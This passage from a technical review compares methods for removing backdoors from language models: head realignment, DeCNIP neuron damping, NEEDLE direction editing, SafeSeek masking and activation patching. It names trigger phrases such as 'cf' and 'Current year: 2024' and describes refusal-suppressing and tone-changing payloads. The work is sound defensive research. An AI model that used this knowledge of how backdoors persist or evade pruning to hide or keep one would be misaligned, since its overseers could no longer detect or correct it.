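where the sum runs over the suspicious heads, A_h is a head's attention matrix and A_safe is the average. The safe heads stay fixed during this step. The model is then fine-tuned on a few clean samples, with a learning rate of 2e-4 for safe heads, 1e-4 for intermediate ones and 5e-6 for suspicious ones. The low rate is meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring the backdoor.

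If necessary, the method scores the heads again and repeats the process. However, the score can't show when the repair is complete, because all the suspicious heads are trained towards the same pattern. If alignment succeeded perfectly, they would attend identically and their similarity would reach its maximum of 1. The score would still mark them as suspicious unless their importance had dropped to zero.

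### What the method needs

PURE and the strategies of Chapagain and colleagues choose heads using only clean text, whereas the method of Jin and colleagues monitors how similar the heads are as inputs arrive. When an input makes them unusually alike, the method uses that input to find and realign the suspicious heads. A defender who has only clean text and wants to repair a model before using it can't apply the method in this form.

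This makes the comparison with PURE unequal, because an input that contains the trigger carries much more information about the backdoor than clean text does. The importance score also requires a label for the suspicious input, and Jin and colleagues don't explain where the label comes from. They also don't report how often clean inputs set off the repair.

### Results on classifiers

Jin and colleagues used the same attacks as in their Fine-Pruning trial and poisoned 20% of the training samples. Each cell gives the ASR in percent after PURE, maximum entropy fine-tuning and realignment, in that order.

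| Attack | BERT, sentiment | BERT, topic | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Llama-2-7B, topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 17.0 / 15.2 / 11.2 | 18.2 / 16.4 / 9.9 | 33.5 / 26.3 / 25.6 | 37.0 / 29.2 / 28.1 |
| HiddenKiller | 35.3 / 38.1 / 15.7 | 33.7 / 12.5 / 11.4 | 40.2 / 28.2 / 20.2 | 43.6 / 26.0 / 30.5 |
| Cbat | 28.2 / 36.1 / 20.4 | 27.2 / 18.4 / 20.8 | 39.5 / 22.6 / 23.1 | 44.8 / 20.0 / 23.5 |
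| NWS | 20.2 / 19.7 / 15.5 | 18.7 / 15.5 / 14.3 | 28.4 / 23.9 / 18.3 | 35.0 / 23.5 / 23.0 |
| BGMAttack | 29.5 / 22.8 / 21.7 | 28.1 / 15.9 / 19.4 | 35.5 / 24.0 / 23.1 | 46.9 / 30.2 / 24.4 |

Realignment had a lower ASR than PURE in all 20 cases. Maximum entropy fine-tuning did better than realignment in five cases, three of them with Cbat, which uses exclamatory sentences as triggers. On BERT, realignment left an average ASR of 16%, compared with 21% for maximum entropy and 26% for PURE. On the larger Llama-2-7B, the averages were 24%, 25% and 38%. Realignment therefore had almost no advantage over maximum entropy in ASR on that model, but it preserved clean accuracy better, with an average of 82.1% against 80.6%.

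The poor results for PURE on Llama-2-7B are hard to interpret. PURE measures the attention of the [CLS] token, which Llama-2 doesn't have, and Jin and colleagues don't describe how they adapted PURE.

Most of the reduction in ASR comes from alignment. On BERT's sentiment classifier with the syntactic trigger, alignment alone left an ASR of 15.0%, while fine-tuning alone left 67.3%. But alignment alone also reduced clean accuracy to 81.1%, and adding fine-tuning brought it back to 90.0%. The suspicious heads evidently also contributed to clean accuracy, which is a reason to repair them instead of deleting them.

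The full method's ASR of 15.7% for this case is well below the 25% that clean BERTs reached in other trials. Jin and colleagues used "negative" as the target label and made their own rewritten texts, so a clean model may also have a lower ASR in their setup. The repaired model may also be biased towards predicting "positive" on rewritten text. Measuring a clean model's ASR, or the repaired model's accuracy on triggered texts of both classes, would help to distinguish these explanations.

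### Results on generated text

For text generation, Jin and colleagues tested backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that either changed the emotional tone of the reply or made the model refuse to answer. The VPI attack is triggered by "Discussing OpenAI", Sleeper Agent by "Current year: 2024", and CBA by both phrases together with "cf". Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 86% to 99% of the time.

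The table compares realignment with three defences that don't prune heads. CleanGen relies on a trusted reference model, MuScleLoRA restricts training to small, regularised weight updates, and GraCeFul filters out poisoned samples. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, first for Llama-2-7B and then for Mistral-7B.

| Payload and attack | CleanGen | MuScleLoRA | GraCeFul | Realignment |
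| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone, VPI | 33.5 / 30.3 | 20.4 / 17.6 | 11.0 / 9.0 | 24.6 / 20.3 |
| Tone, Sleeper Agent | 26.2 / 26.2 | 18.6 / 14.1 | 17.4 / 15.5 | 17.0 / 25.7 |
| Tone, CBA | 34.3 / 25.5 | 21.8 / 18.2 | 16.5 / 17.3 | 23.2 / 18.1 |
| Refusal, VPI | 28.0 / 25.1 | 19.6 / 16.5 | 20.2 / 17.4 | 14.5 / 15.1 |
| Refusal, Sleeper Agent | 25.8 / 19.5 | 16.4 / 13.7 | 21.5 / 15.4 | 11.4 / 8.5 |
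| Refusal, CBA | 24.9 / 24.8 | 19.2 / 14.8 | 21.0 / 16.5 | 15.4 / 11.3 |

Realignment had the lowest ASR in all six refusal cases, but GraCeFul did better in five of the six tone cases, with similar clean accuracy. Jin and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to suppress because there are few ways to refuse. A change of tone, they say, affects word choice throughout the reply and may not concentrate attention on the trigger. If so, methods that rely on unusual attention will do worst on the subtler payloads.

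### Heads that still attend to a trigger after a successful defence

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, select heads to study the effect of a defence, but do not prune them. In their defence, a developer training a model on data that may be poisoned plants four extra triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", each paired with a string of random words. This encourages the model to treat the attacker's trigger and the planted ones as similar. The developer then uses 128 clean samples to train the model to answer normally when the planted triggers appear, which also weakens the attacker's backdoor.

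The defence was tested on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, with rude replies or refusals as the payload. When the trigger was a syntactic rewriting of the instruction and the payload was a rude reply, fine-tuning on the 128 clean samples left an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.5% on Llama-2 and 79.8% on Qwen3, while the defence left 0% on both. When the trigger was the style of a rewriting by GPT-4o, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of only 1.8% and 7.3%, respectively. A syntactic backdoor can therefore be much harder to remove from a large generative model than the trials on BERT suggest.

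A clean model's ASR in these tests depends on the payload. A clean Llama-2 never replied rudely to syntactically rewritten instructions, but it refused 33% of them. Some rewritings had lost the request. For example, a question about a car's average speed became a statement that "it's an average per hour". After the defence, the ASR for refusals was 1.8%, so the training probably made the model less likely to refuse unclear instructions in general.

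To find the heads involved, Kim and Lee applied the drifting study's criterion to the attacker's trigger, "cf", and flagged the query and key matrices of every head that met the criterion. They left out the value matrices, which don't affect a head's attention weights, and report that including them led to failures in removing the backdoor.

The defence reduced the share of flagged heads to about 20%. Average attention to "cf" fell much less, from 0.37 to 0.28 on Llama-2 and from 0.48 to 0.43 on Qwen3. Yet with refusal as the payload, the attack success rate for "cf" fell from 87.6% to 1.8% on Llama-2 and from 42.2% to 0% on Qwen3. The backdoor had almost stopped working even though the trigger still attracted a lot of attention, so pruning every head that attends to a trigger could remove heads that no longer do any harm.

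## Pruning feed-forward neurons in generative models

Li and colleagues designed their defence, DeCNIP, for chat models that refuse harmful requests until a trigger appears. The defender first searches for inputs that have the same effect as the unknown trigger, then damps the feed-forward neurons that respond to those inputs, leaving the attention heads unchanged. Across five models, this lowered the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 65.18% to 2.90%. Every backdoor tested removed the model's refusals, and the search relies on that, so the result may not extend to backdoors with other effects.

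### Why methods for classifiers don't transfer directly

PURE ranks heads by the attention of the [CLS] token, which generative models lack. Jin and colleagues instead use the attention from generated tokens to the prompt. This can be measured only after the model has generated a reply, and the reply to a clean prompt may not involve any of the heads that the backdoor uses.

Knowing when to stop pruning is also harder for generative models because their outputs can't be checked against a single correct label. For example, a request for a plan to save electricity at home has many good answers, so the defender needs a benchmark or a judge model to tell whether pruning has damaged the model.

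The payload is also a whole reply, which may take hundreds of next-token predictions. Once the reply has begun by agreeing to the request, the model may continue from its own words with little influence from the trigger. The neurons that matter for the backdoor may therefore be active only near the start, and averaging their activations over the whole reply can hide them. A neuron with an activation of 10 on the first 5 tokens and 0 on the next 95 has an average of 0.5.

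According to *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Fine-Pruning, PURE and Obliviate all require the defender to have clean data from the task the model will perform and to know whether that task is classification or generation. Obliviate zeroes suspicious parts of an adapter, a small module that a developer trains in place of the whole model. A general chat model has no single task from which to take clean data.

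### Searching for inputs that act like the trigger

DeCNIP's search relies on two observations that Li and colleagues made on backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One is that the backdoor can work without the exact trigger. Llama-2 answered 70% of 50 harmful questions with the trigger "BadMagic", 36% with only "Magic", and 32% with only "gic". Qwen2.5 answered 50%, 18% and 6%, respectively.

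These alternatives are all pieces of the original trigger, so they don't show that unrelated strings would work. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the backdoored models answered the same questions with no trigger. If Llama-2 answered 30% of them without one, "gic" would have almost no effect.

The other observation concerns Llama-2's internal activations. In layer 1, harmful requests produce much the same activations with and without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the trigger has moved these activations towards those of harmless requests. In layer 31, harmful requests with the trigger have activations more similar to those of harmless requests than to those of harmful requests without it. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

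DeCNIP therefore uses 50 harmful and 100 harmless requests to search for a short string that makes the model's output on the harmful requests resemble its output on the harmless ones. The search uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, and keeps a string if the model then complies with enough of the harmful requests. The defender doesn't need the real trigger, but must already suspect that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests.

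### Which neurons the method marks

For each layer, DeCNIP averages every neuron's activation over three sets of prompts: harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a recovered string. The neuron's normal level N is the mean of its averages on harmless and plain harmful requests. Its triggered level T is its average on harmful requests with a recovered string. An over-activated neuron satisfies

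N > 0, T > 0, T − N > η and (T − N)/N > λ

and a sign-flipping neuron satisfies

N × T < 0 and |T − N| > η

For Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues set η to 1 and λ to 0.25. The table applies these thresholds to some invented neurons.

| Normal level N | Triggered level T | Marked? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | Rises by 2, or 100% |
| 5 | 6.1 | No | Rises by 1.1, but only 22% |
| −0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | Changes sign, with a difference of 1.4 |
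| −0.4 | 0.4 | No | Changes sign, but the difference is only 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | No | Falls but stays positive |
| −2 | −4 | No | Both levels are negative |

Ignoring the neuron that falls from 4 to 2 makes sense, because damping only shrinks a neuron's effect and can't restore one that the trigger has weakened.

Ignoring the neuron that goes from −2 to −4 is harder to justify. In a gated block, reversing the signs of both a neuron's column in the "up" matrix and its row in the "down" matrix leaves the model's output unchanged. But it turns this neuron into one that goes from 2 to 4, which the rule marks. So the rule can mark a neuron in one model but not in another that behaves identically on every input.

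Averaging harmless and harmful requests together causes another problem. Suppose a neuron's level averages 0 on harmless requests and 4 on harmful ones, with or without a recovered string. Its normal level is 2 and its triggered level is 4, so the rule marks it, although the string has no effect on it. Such a neuron may help the model recognise harmful requests, and damping it could weaken refusals. Li and colleagues define a backdoor neuron as one whose triggered level differs from its level on both kinds of ordinary request, but their formula doesn't enforce this. Comparing the triggered level separately with the harmful average would enforce it.

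### What the damping does

Li and colleagues give 0.1 as the default damping factor, but their list of settings has 0.01. They work through the model layer by layer and measure each layer after damping the earlier ones, so the measurements reflect those edits.

The rule checks the gate, up and down matrices separately. It looks for sign flips only in the up and down matrices, because the activation function after the gate already suppresses negative values. Damping a neuron in more than one matrix compounds the effect. For example, a gate value of 4 becomes 3.93 after SiLU. Multiplying the gate weights by 0.1 reduces the gate value to 0.4, which becomes 0.24 after SiLU, about 6% of the original. If the rule also marks the neuron in the up matrix, the neuron's contribution drops to about 0.6% of the original.

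In the down matrix, the units that DeCNIP marks appear to be entries of the block's output vector rather than hidden neurons. Damping one shrinks everything the block adds to that entry of the residual stream. Li and colleagues left each matrix out of the edit in turn, using a backdoor from the weight-editing attack BadEdit. Leaving out the down matrix raised ASR the most on all five models. The increase was largest on Llama-3.1-8B, where ASR was 0.42% with the full method, 0.69% without the gate matrix, 1.22% without the up matrix, and 11.08% without the down matrix.

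DeCNIP damped between 0.04% and 0.13% of neurons, depending on the model and attack. In Llama-2-7B, 0.1% of the hidden neurons would be about 350, or 11 per layer. Li and colleagues chose η and λ for each model to keep the share of damped neurons within a reasonable range, so the share doesn't measure how much of the network the backdoor uses. The same neurons evidently also contribute to the models' general abilities, since setting their weights to zero badly damaged those abilities.

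### Results on five models

The trial covered four attacks. VPI and Sleeper Agent plant the backdoor by fine-tuning, with the same trigger phrases as in Jin and colleagues' trial. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit edit the weights directly, with the triggers "BadMagic" and "cf". Li and colleagues tested each model on 712 harmful requests that they had not used to find the neurons. An attack counted as successful on a request only if one classifier labeled the reply unsafe and another labeled it as following the instruction.

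The table gives the mean ASR over the four attacks, in percent. "Fine-tuning" means training on a public set of safety examples, and "gradient" is the head-pruning rule from Chapagain and colleagues.

| Model | No defence | General pruning | Fine-tuning | PURE | Gradient | DeCNIP, recovered strings | DeCNIP, real triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36 | 20.93 | 54.06 | 20.90 | 27.95 | 9.39 | 10.45 |
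| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08 | 37.02 | 52.67 | 58.89 | 50.11 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01 | 25.56 | 2.05 | 14.38 | 13.37 | 4.43 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92 | 32.50 | 1.22 | 30.77 | 31.04 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55 | 33.27 | 3.06 | 34.20 | 32.99 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 65.18 | 29.86 | 22.61 | 31.83 | 31.09 | 2.90 | 2.52 |

DeCNIP's mean on recovered strings is slightly higher, about 3.4%, when calculated from the results for individual attacks, mostly because those results average 2.08% on Qwen3 instead of 0.01%. The difference is too small to change how DeCNIP compares with the other defences.

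General pruning uses Wanda, a method for making models smaller. Chen and colleagues explain that Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input on ordinary prompts, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 whose input averages 0.1 scores 0.05, so Wanda removes it before a weight of 0.01 whose input averages 100, which scores 1. The score uses no information about backdoors, yet the mean attack success rate fell by more than half. PURE and gradient pruning did no better on average, and they did clearly worse on Llama-3.1.

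This is weak evidence against head pruning in general. Li and colleagues retrained PURE and the gradient method on harmful requests and kept the other default settings, but they don't explain what replaced PURE's [CLS] token or its accuracy threshold. Both methods also greatly reduced the models' general abilities, which can itself lower ASR because a model that writes nonsense doesn't follow harmful instructions. Models pruned with DeCNIP kept most of their general abilities, so general damage probably doesn't explain their low ASR.

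The mean ASR after safety fine-tuning combines very different results. Fine-tuning left an ASR of only 1% to 3% on Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but more than 50% on the two Llama models. DeCNIP's clear advantage in ASR is therefore on Llama. However, fine-tuning almost completely destroyed Qwen2.5's ability to write code.

DeCNIP was also not always the best defence. On Llama-2, it left an ASR of 16% for both VPI and JailbreakEdit with the real triggers. PURE left 22% for VPI but only 3% for JailbreakEdit.

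Li and colleagues also tested DeCNIP on a much larger model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, against all four attacks. It reduced the mean ASR from 56.53% to 7.33%, so the method can work at ten times the size, though somewhat less completely than on most of the smaller models.

After DeCNIP damped the marked neurons, harmful requests with a trigger no longer resembled harmless ones in the middle layers. In the last layers, they came to resemble harmful requests without a trigger, which the model refuses. This is consistent with DeCNIP restoring refusals. Li and colleagues don't report a test that damps the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or of the most active ones. Such a test would show how much the marking rule contributes.

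### Whether the search finds the backdoor

The recovered strings are mostly meaningless mixtures of code fragments, punctuation and unrelated words, and don't look like the real triggers. They worked about as well as the real triggers on average, and sometimes better. On the Sleeper Agent version of Gemma-2, one string made the model comply with 57% of requests, compared with 37% for the real trigger.

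A recovered string that works better than the trigger may have little to do with the backdoor, because gradient search can also find jailbreaks, strings that make ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues do not report testing the recovered strings on models without a backdoor, which would show whether they are jailbreaks of this kind.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and tested whether a defender could recover the triggers. Three gradient-based search methods never found a planted trigger and produced generic jailbreaks instead. Li and colleagues based their search on one of these methods, which gives a strong reason to suspect that the triggers they found are also generic jailbreaks.

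A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, into roughly 150 test prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This is a best case for the defender, because the trigger was always among the candidates. A defender looking for "Current year: 2024" would have to try phrases as well as single tokens, and there are far too many phrases to test them all.

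Even a high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't prove that a candidate is the trigger. On a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token had an ASR of 53%. On a backdoored Qwen3-4B, 344 other candidates ranked above the real trigger. Planting a backdoor can also weaken refusals in general. Two of the backdoored models complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests without a trigger, so the lack of no-trigger figures for DeCNIP matters.

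Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate many jailbreaks from planted triggers. They measure how strongly the model is refusing by a number B, the component of its internal vector along a direction associated with refusal. They then compute

M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. M describes how a change in the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal, and σ₁ is its largest singular value. For a candidate c, the suppression ratio is

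ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If adding a candidate lowers σ₁ from 10 to 2, the ratio is 0.2. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks with a high attack success rate and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

DeCNIP could use this filter before marking neurons, but if its search returns only jailbreaks, the filter might remove every candidate. The defender would then need another source of candidates, such as the token list.

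### Why damping can work without the real trigger

DeCNIP also disabled the real triggers, reducing their mean ASR from 65.18% to 2.52%, and this is the best reply to the objection. A defender mainly wants to stop the harmful behaviour, and recovers the trigger only to help do that.

This could happen in at least two ways. Jailbreaks and backdoors may suppress refusal through some of the same neurons, so damping the neurons that respond to one also weakens the other. Or the damping may make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general, whatever jailbreak or trigger string comes with them. Hughes and colleagues found that the suppression ratio differs between jailbreaks and triggers, which suggests that their mechanisms are not identical, but they could still share the neurons that are important for suppressing refusal.

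To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could test DeCNIP against new jailbreaks and check whether the damped models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. If DeCNIP only makes the model refuse more often, it is a general defence against loss of refusal, and there is little reason to expect it to remove a backdoor that changes tone or inserts insecure code.

The search also relies on the real trigger's attack success rate (ASR), which a defender would not know. Li and colleagues keep a recovered string only if its ASR is above 90% of the real trigger's. That threshold would be about 72% for the BadEdit version of Llama-2, where the real trigger had an ASR of 80%, and about 27% for Gemma-2, where the mean was 30%. A defender who used a fixed threshold of 70% on both would have rejected every string found on Gemma-2, since none exceeded 57% on the test requests. A lower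 threshold would accept weaker strings on Llama-2, and it is unknown how this would affect which neurons the method marks.

### Backdoors with other payloads

When the payload is a rude reply, DeCNIP's search has no suitable target, because the reply to a triggered prompt does not resemble the reply to a harmless one. A defender could instead search for strings that cause rudeness, but only after guessing that rudeness is the payload. Pruning may also work less well on such backdoors, since Hughes and colleagues found that sentiment-changing backdoors survived ordinary pruning better than refusal-suppressing ones.

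*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested a related method, NEEDLE, on three other payloads, in which the trigger made the model reply with an insult, refuse an ordinary request or insert a secret key into code. NEEDLE edits a direction in the residual stream instead of damping whole neurons, and it requires the defender to know the trigger. It estimates this backdoor direction, b, from the difference between the model's average internal vectors on triggered and ordinary replies. It then changes the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks so that they add nothing along b.

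On Gemma-3-4B with the insult payload and a BadNets trigger, removing this direction reduced ASR to 5.5%, but raised the share of harmful replies to harmful requests by 14 percentage points. So even a backdoor that only makes the model insulting can overlap with the directions that control refusal. To protect refusal, Kim and colleagues estimate four such directions, put them in a matrix R, and replace each output matrix W by

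W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. To see how this differs from damping, suppose there is one refusal direction, (1, 0), the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron adds (1, 2) to the residual stream.

| Edit | Vector the neuron adds | Component along backdoor | Component along refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
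| None | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Damping by 0.1 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| NEEDLE | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 |

Damping weakens the neuron's contributions to refusal and to the backdoor equally. NEEDLE removes the backdoor component and keeps the refusal component, but it changes the rest of the vector. This protected refusal only partially, because editing one layer changes the inputs to later ones. NEEDLE therefore edits the layers in order and corrects the refusal components as it goes. With these steps, the increase in harmful replies fell from 14 points to about 6.

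NEEDLE reduced the mean ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. It completely removed the backdoors that insert a key into code. It did worst when the payload was a refusal, with an ASR of up to 15.5%, probably because these backdoors overlap heavily with the behaviour that NEEDLE protects.

Kim and colleagues also tested BD-VAX, which does not need the trigger and is closer to pruning. The defender plants new backdoors in copies of the model and records which components change, then suppresses those components in the suspect model and fine-tunes it. BD-VAX left a mean ASR of 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen, compared with 69% and 65% for fine-tuning alone.

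The results for BD-VAX varied greatly between attacks, with standard deviations of 35 and 29 points. On Qwen, no fine-tuning defence, including BD-VAX, reduced the ASR for key insertion with a BadNets trigger below 74%. Finding the components that change when a defender plants their own backdoor is therefore not enough to remove every payload.

Chen and colleagues take a similar approach with ProtoPurify. They train pairs of models from the same base, one with a backdoor and one without, and subtract their weights to get a "backdoor vector". They combine many of these vectors into prototypes and choose the one that best matches the suspect model. ProtoPurify then splits the suspect model's weight changes into components and scales down those that align with the prototype.

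The method edits only the layers above the point where the alignment rises sharply, to protect the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues report an ASR below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in clean performance, on both classification and generation. They also report that the method withstands attackers who know about it. However, leaving the lower layers unedited could make it vulnerable to attacks that deliberately poison them, such as the layer-wise attack that PURE struggled to remove.

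### Attention heads in generative models

Attention heads can still matter despite DeCNIP's low ASR, because the trigger's information has to reach the position where the model writes its reply. Jin and colleagues tested the two parts of their head-realignment method separately on backdoors that change tone or cause refusals. On Llama-2-7B, realigning the suspicious heads without fine-tuning left an ASR of 18% to 30%, while fine-tuning alone left 50% to 69%. On Mistral-7B, the ranges were 11% to 28% and 31% to 54%. Changing the heads therefore accounts for most of the reduction, and it works to some extent on payloads for which DeCNIP has no results.

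Individual heads can also have a large effect. In *Backdoor Collapse*, making one head's attention uniform in an important layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. On BERT, however, removing every drifting head left the backdoor mostly intact. The Qwen experiment used known triggers to measure each head's effect, so a defender without the trigger would need another way to find the right head.

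## Where a backdoor sits in a transformer

Researchers call a backdoor localized in three senses. It may depend on certain layers and token positions, such as the vector at the trigger's last word in layer 4. It may depend on a few attention heads or neurons, or its effect may lie along a single direction in activation space, the space of possible residual stream vectors.

Pruning requires the backdoor to depend on a few heads or neurons. A backdoor may not meet this requirement even if all the information about its trigger passes through one token position, because dozens of heads may have carried it there. The same is true when one direction in activation space captures the whole backdoor, since every neuron in a layer may contribute a little to that direction.

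### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another and measures how the output changes. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers put harmless backdoors into the pre-training data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

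Lasnier and colleagues took 1,000 English passages and made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. To test an attention head, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on passages followed by the real trigger, and record the head's average output.
2. Run it on a passage followed by a fake trigger, and note the probability of y, the first token of the French translation of what comes next.
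3. Repeat step 2 with the head's output replaced by the recorded average.

The head's score is

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

If replacing the head raises the probability of the French token from 1% to 10%, Δ is about 2.3. Since the fake triggers are also Latin, a head that responds to Latin words in general should score close to zero.

Pruning a head with a high patching score may not disable the backdoor, because patching adds information about the trigger to a run that lacks it, while pruning removes a head from a run that has it. Two heads that carry the same information can both score high, even though pruning either one changes little. A backdoor may also need two heads together, in which case pruning either one breaks it but patching either one alone may do nothing. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025)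 describes zeroing or corrupting a component in a normal run as a complementary test of whether the component is necessary. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a similar caution from Heimersheim and Nanda that patching shows a causal contribution in a particular set-up, not the model's whole algorithm.

### Heads that carry both the trigger and the language

A few heads in each Gaperon model had high scores. In the 8-billion-parameter model, these heads were mostly in the upper third of the layers, like the drifting heads in BERT.

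Lasnier and colleagues then looked for the heads that normally encode the output language by repeating the procedure without triggers, comparing French passages with English ones. They listed the ten highest-scoring heads from each test and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With ten heads per list, X shared heads give an index of X/(20 − X).

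The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so the lists shared three to six heads. For two random lists, the expected index is below 0.01. Mostly the same heads also encoded Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers, so the backdoor training probably didn't create these heads.

The head with the greatest overlap also produced similar output after the French trigger and after ordinary French text, and likewise for German. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Similarity between French and German was closer to zero. The trigger therefore seems to make these heads do roughly what French or German text makes them do.

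This overlap is a problem for pruning. If six of the ten main trigger heads are also among the ten main language heads, removing all ten trigger heads would remove most of the main language heads. Removing only the other four would spare the main language heads, but the six shared heads could still carry the trigger's effect. Lasnier and colleagues pruned only shared heads, so their results don't show how well removing only the unshared trigger heads would work.

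For German, pruning shared heads raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, by about 0.2 to 50 more than pruning the same number of random heads did. This happened both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, so pruning the shared heads weakened both the backdoor and the model's normal ability in German.

For French, pruning the shared heads made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other routes for producing it. If so, the backdoor can also use those routes, and pruning the shared heads would not remove it. The test may also understate the effect of pruning, because the model predicts each word from the correct French words before it. After the first few words, it can continue in French without the trigger.

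Pruning heads that are inactive on clean text is also less reliable when heads are shared. A head that encodes French is active on French text, so a defender with multilingual data would keep it, but one with only English data might find it inactive and prune it. The damage to the model's French wouldn't show up on English benchmarks.

Switching to French uses an ability that Gaperon already has. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether backdoors with harmful payloads reuse existing heads in the same way.

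### From the trigger's last token to the output

Lasnier and colleagues also patched whole layers at each token of the trigger. They found that information about the trigger had collected at its last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. In the largest model, this took four to seven layers. For the German trigger in the smallest model, however, the information first appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

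The token position is partly a result of the set-up. In a decoder, the last token of the trigger is the first position that can attend to the whole trigger, and here it is also the position from which the model predicts the first French or German word. If the trigger came at the start of a long prompt, heads would still have to carry the information from there to the end. The model detects the trigger early, well before the layers that contain most of the high-scoring heads, and this result is more informative than the token position.

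*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. According to the summary in *LLM Forensics*, early attention heads combine the trigger's words at its last token. The middle layers then carry the signal in a form that ordinary tests for language don't detect, and the last layer's feed-forward block uses it to make French words more likely. The backdoor is highly localized by position because the whole signal passes through the last trigger token. But corrupting the whole vector there can also damage normal abilities, because it carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word.

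The early heads that combine the words might be better targets for pruning than the late heads that encode language. Pruning the early heads would work only if there are few of them and the model doesn't also need them to combine ordinary words into phrases.

*LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders to test which parts of this route control the switch, by removing the features that responded to the trigger. In layer 15 of the same model, removing them from the residual stream cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and in German from 92% to 0%. In one run, removing a set of attention features had no effect, even though one of them detected the French trigger perfectly.

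This is expected if the trigger's information is already in the residual stream by about layer 4, because neither removing features from layer 15's attention output nor pruning that layer's heads and neurons deletes it. In the last layer, even removing features from the residual stream failed, and the share of French rose from 71% to 77%. The model had apparently turned the trigger's signal into ordinary French output by then.

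*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) had earlier identified feed-forward blocks as the most important parts of the backdoor mechanism. However, it studied whole blocks, each containing thousands of neurons, so a defender who prunes neurons would still have to find out which ones matter.

### Small sets of neurons that are enough to prune

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some backdoors depend on few units. Yu and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units whose removal disables a known backdoor. They gave each unit a mask of 0 or 1 and trained all the masks together to preserve the model's behaviour on clean inputs, make it respond to triggered inputs as if the trigger were absent, and remove as few units as possible. They call every output of a weight matrix a neuron, so their neurons include outputs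 of the query, key and value matrices as well as feed-forward ones.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse any request that begins with a certain three-word phrase. The attack succeeded every time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after removing different kinds of units, on the dataset used to plant the backdoor and on another dataset.

| Units removed | Share removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, different dataset |
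| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 0.42% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Heads | 3.61% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Heads and neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Removing 37 of the model's 1,024 heads (3.61%) left some of the backdoor, while removing 0.42% of neurons left almost none. Removing only neurons or only heads barely changed the score on a mathematics benchmark, but letting the search remove both lowered it from 72.5% to 65.1%.

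Removing neurons also worked against other payloads. Removing 0.13% of them cut the ASR of a backdoor that makes Llama comply with harmful requests from 90.6% to 5.5%. A backdoor that mislabels news articles rewritten as poetry was harder to remove from Llama, where its ASR fell from 100% to 15.2% on the original dataset and to only 30.1% on the different one. On Qwen3-8B, the ASR of the same kind of backdoor fell to 10.9% and 6.6%, respectively, so pruning can work even when the trigger is spread over a whole text.

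These results show that a small set of neurons can be necessary for a backdoor, which is all that pruning requires. But the search used 100 examples and the real trigger, so a defender without the trigger couldn't run it. The pruning rules that need only clean text may select quite different neurons.

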